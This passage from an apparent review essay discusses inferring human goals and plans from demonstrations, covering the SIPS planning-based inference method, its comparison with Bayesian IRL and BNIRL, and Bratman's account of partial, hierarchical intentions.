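This weakens Michini's argument that a reward, unlike a policy, stays useful when conditions change. The argument holds when the reward is for what the person ultimately wants. But a reward for an intermediate step is much like a policy in that it records a solution to the old problem.

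Learning a full reward function doesn't guarantee success on a new map either. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. An analyst who infers a reward in one building may therefore need a different one in another, even if the demonstrator wants the same thing in both.

### Inferring plans as well as goals

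Planning-based goal inference treats intermediate steps as consequences of a goal. The method in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), assumes that a person looks ahead only so far, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. It works as follows:

1. Start with many hypotheses, each consisting of a possible goal and an empty plan.
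2. When a hypothesis has no planned action for the present situation, extend its plan by searching a randomly chosen number of states.
3. After each observation, give more weight to the hypotheses that predicted it.
4. When a few hypotheses have most of the weight, discard the improbable ones and try variations on the rest.

The method places randomness in the planning, whereas the softmax rule places it in each separate action. This lets the method explain the behavior of an agent that has to go back for a second key.

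SIPS can also recognize a goal that an agent has made impossible to reach. In one maze, the agent needs two more keys to reach a blue gem, but it uses its first key on a door that only brings it closer. SIPS rules out the red gem when the agent walks past the door to it, and infers that the goal is the blue gem when the agent unlocks the wrong door. BNIRL with visited states as candidates could not infer this goal, because the agent never reaches the blue gem.

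The researchers showed eight people ten recordings, six of them with inefficient or failed plans, and asked about the agent's goal every six steps. They then compared these inferences with the average human judgement, and the correlation was 0.89 for SIPS and 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. In the recording with the second key, Bayesian IRL continued to favour the yellow gem, because an agent following the softmax rule may well undo its own earlier steps.

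Eight people is a very small sample, and agreeing with observers isn't the same as being right about the agent. Results are more mixed in the tests with known goals. Halfway through a recording, SIPS ranked the true goal first 74% of the time in the maze with gems, compared with 60% for a version of Bayesian IRL that was told in advance which states the recordings would visit. But in a simulated attack on computer servers, SIPS scored 87% and the other method 100%. On recordings of real people, SIPS was right 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with lettered blocks, after seeing three quarters of each recording. The planning model therefore works reasonably well on people, though it was not fitted to them.

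SIPS is limited to one final goal per recording, which it chooses from a short list of 3 to 20 entries in these tests. BNIRL infers the number of goals but doesn't represent any of them as a means to another. To describe a person who runs two errands and needs a key for one of them, a model would have to infer two goals and treat getting the key as a means to one of them.

The philosopher Michael Bratman described intentions in much this way in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that plans are partial, because people commit to an end and leave many details for later, and hierarchical, because the means are subordinate to the ends. Someone who intends to spend August in Lisbon may not have decided how to get there. If they choose the train and the drivers go on strike, they look for a flight and still intend to go. A list with the railway station and Lisbon as equal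 subgoals doesn't show which one the traveller would give up.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* cites Bratman for the idea that a partial plan is an intention. SIPS models partial plans, since its agents fill in their plans as they go, but it doesn't model the hierarchical structure of plans, which the paper lists as a limitation. The researchers suggest representing goals and plans with grammars or programs, in which one goal can contain others.

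With demonstrations from only one map, no model can always distinguish a means from an end. If a driver crosses the same bridge every day on the way to the market, the bridge may just be the quickest route, or the driver may like the view. Changing the map can help settle this. If a quicker tunnel opens, a driver who switches to it was using the bridge as a means, while one who still takes the bridge probably cares about it. The closest experiment so far is Park and colleagues' pipe test, in which the subgoals that BNIRL learned on a straight pipe were useless on bent ones.
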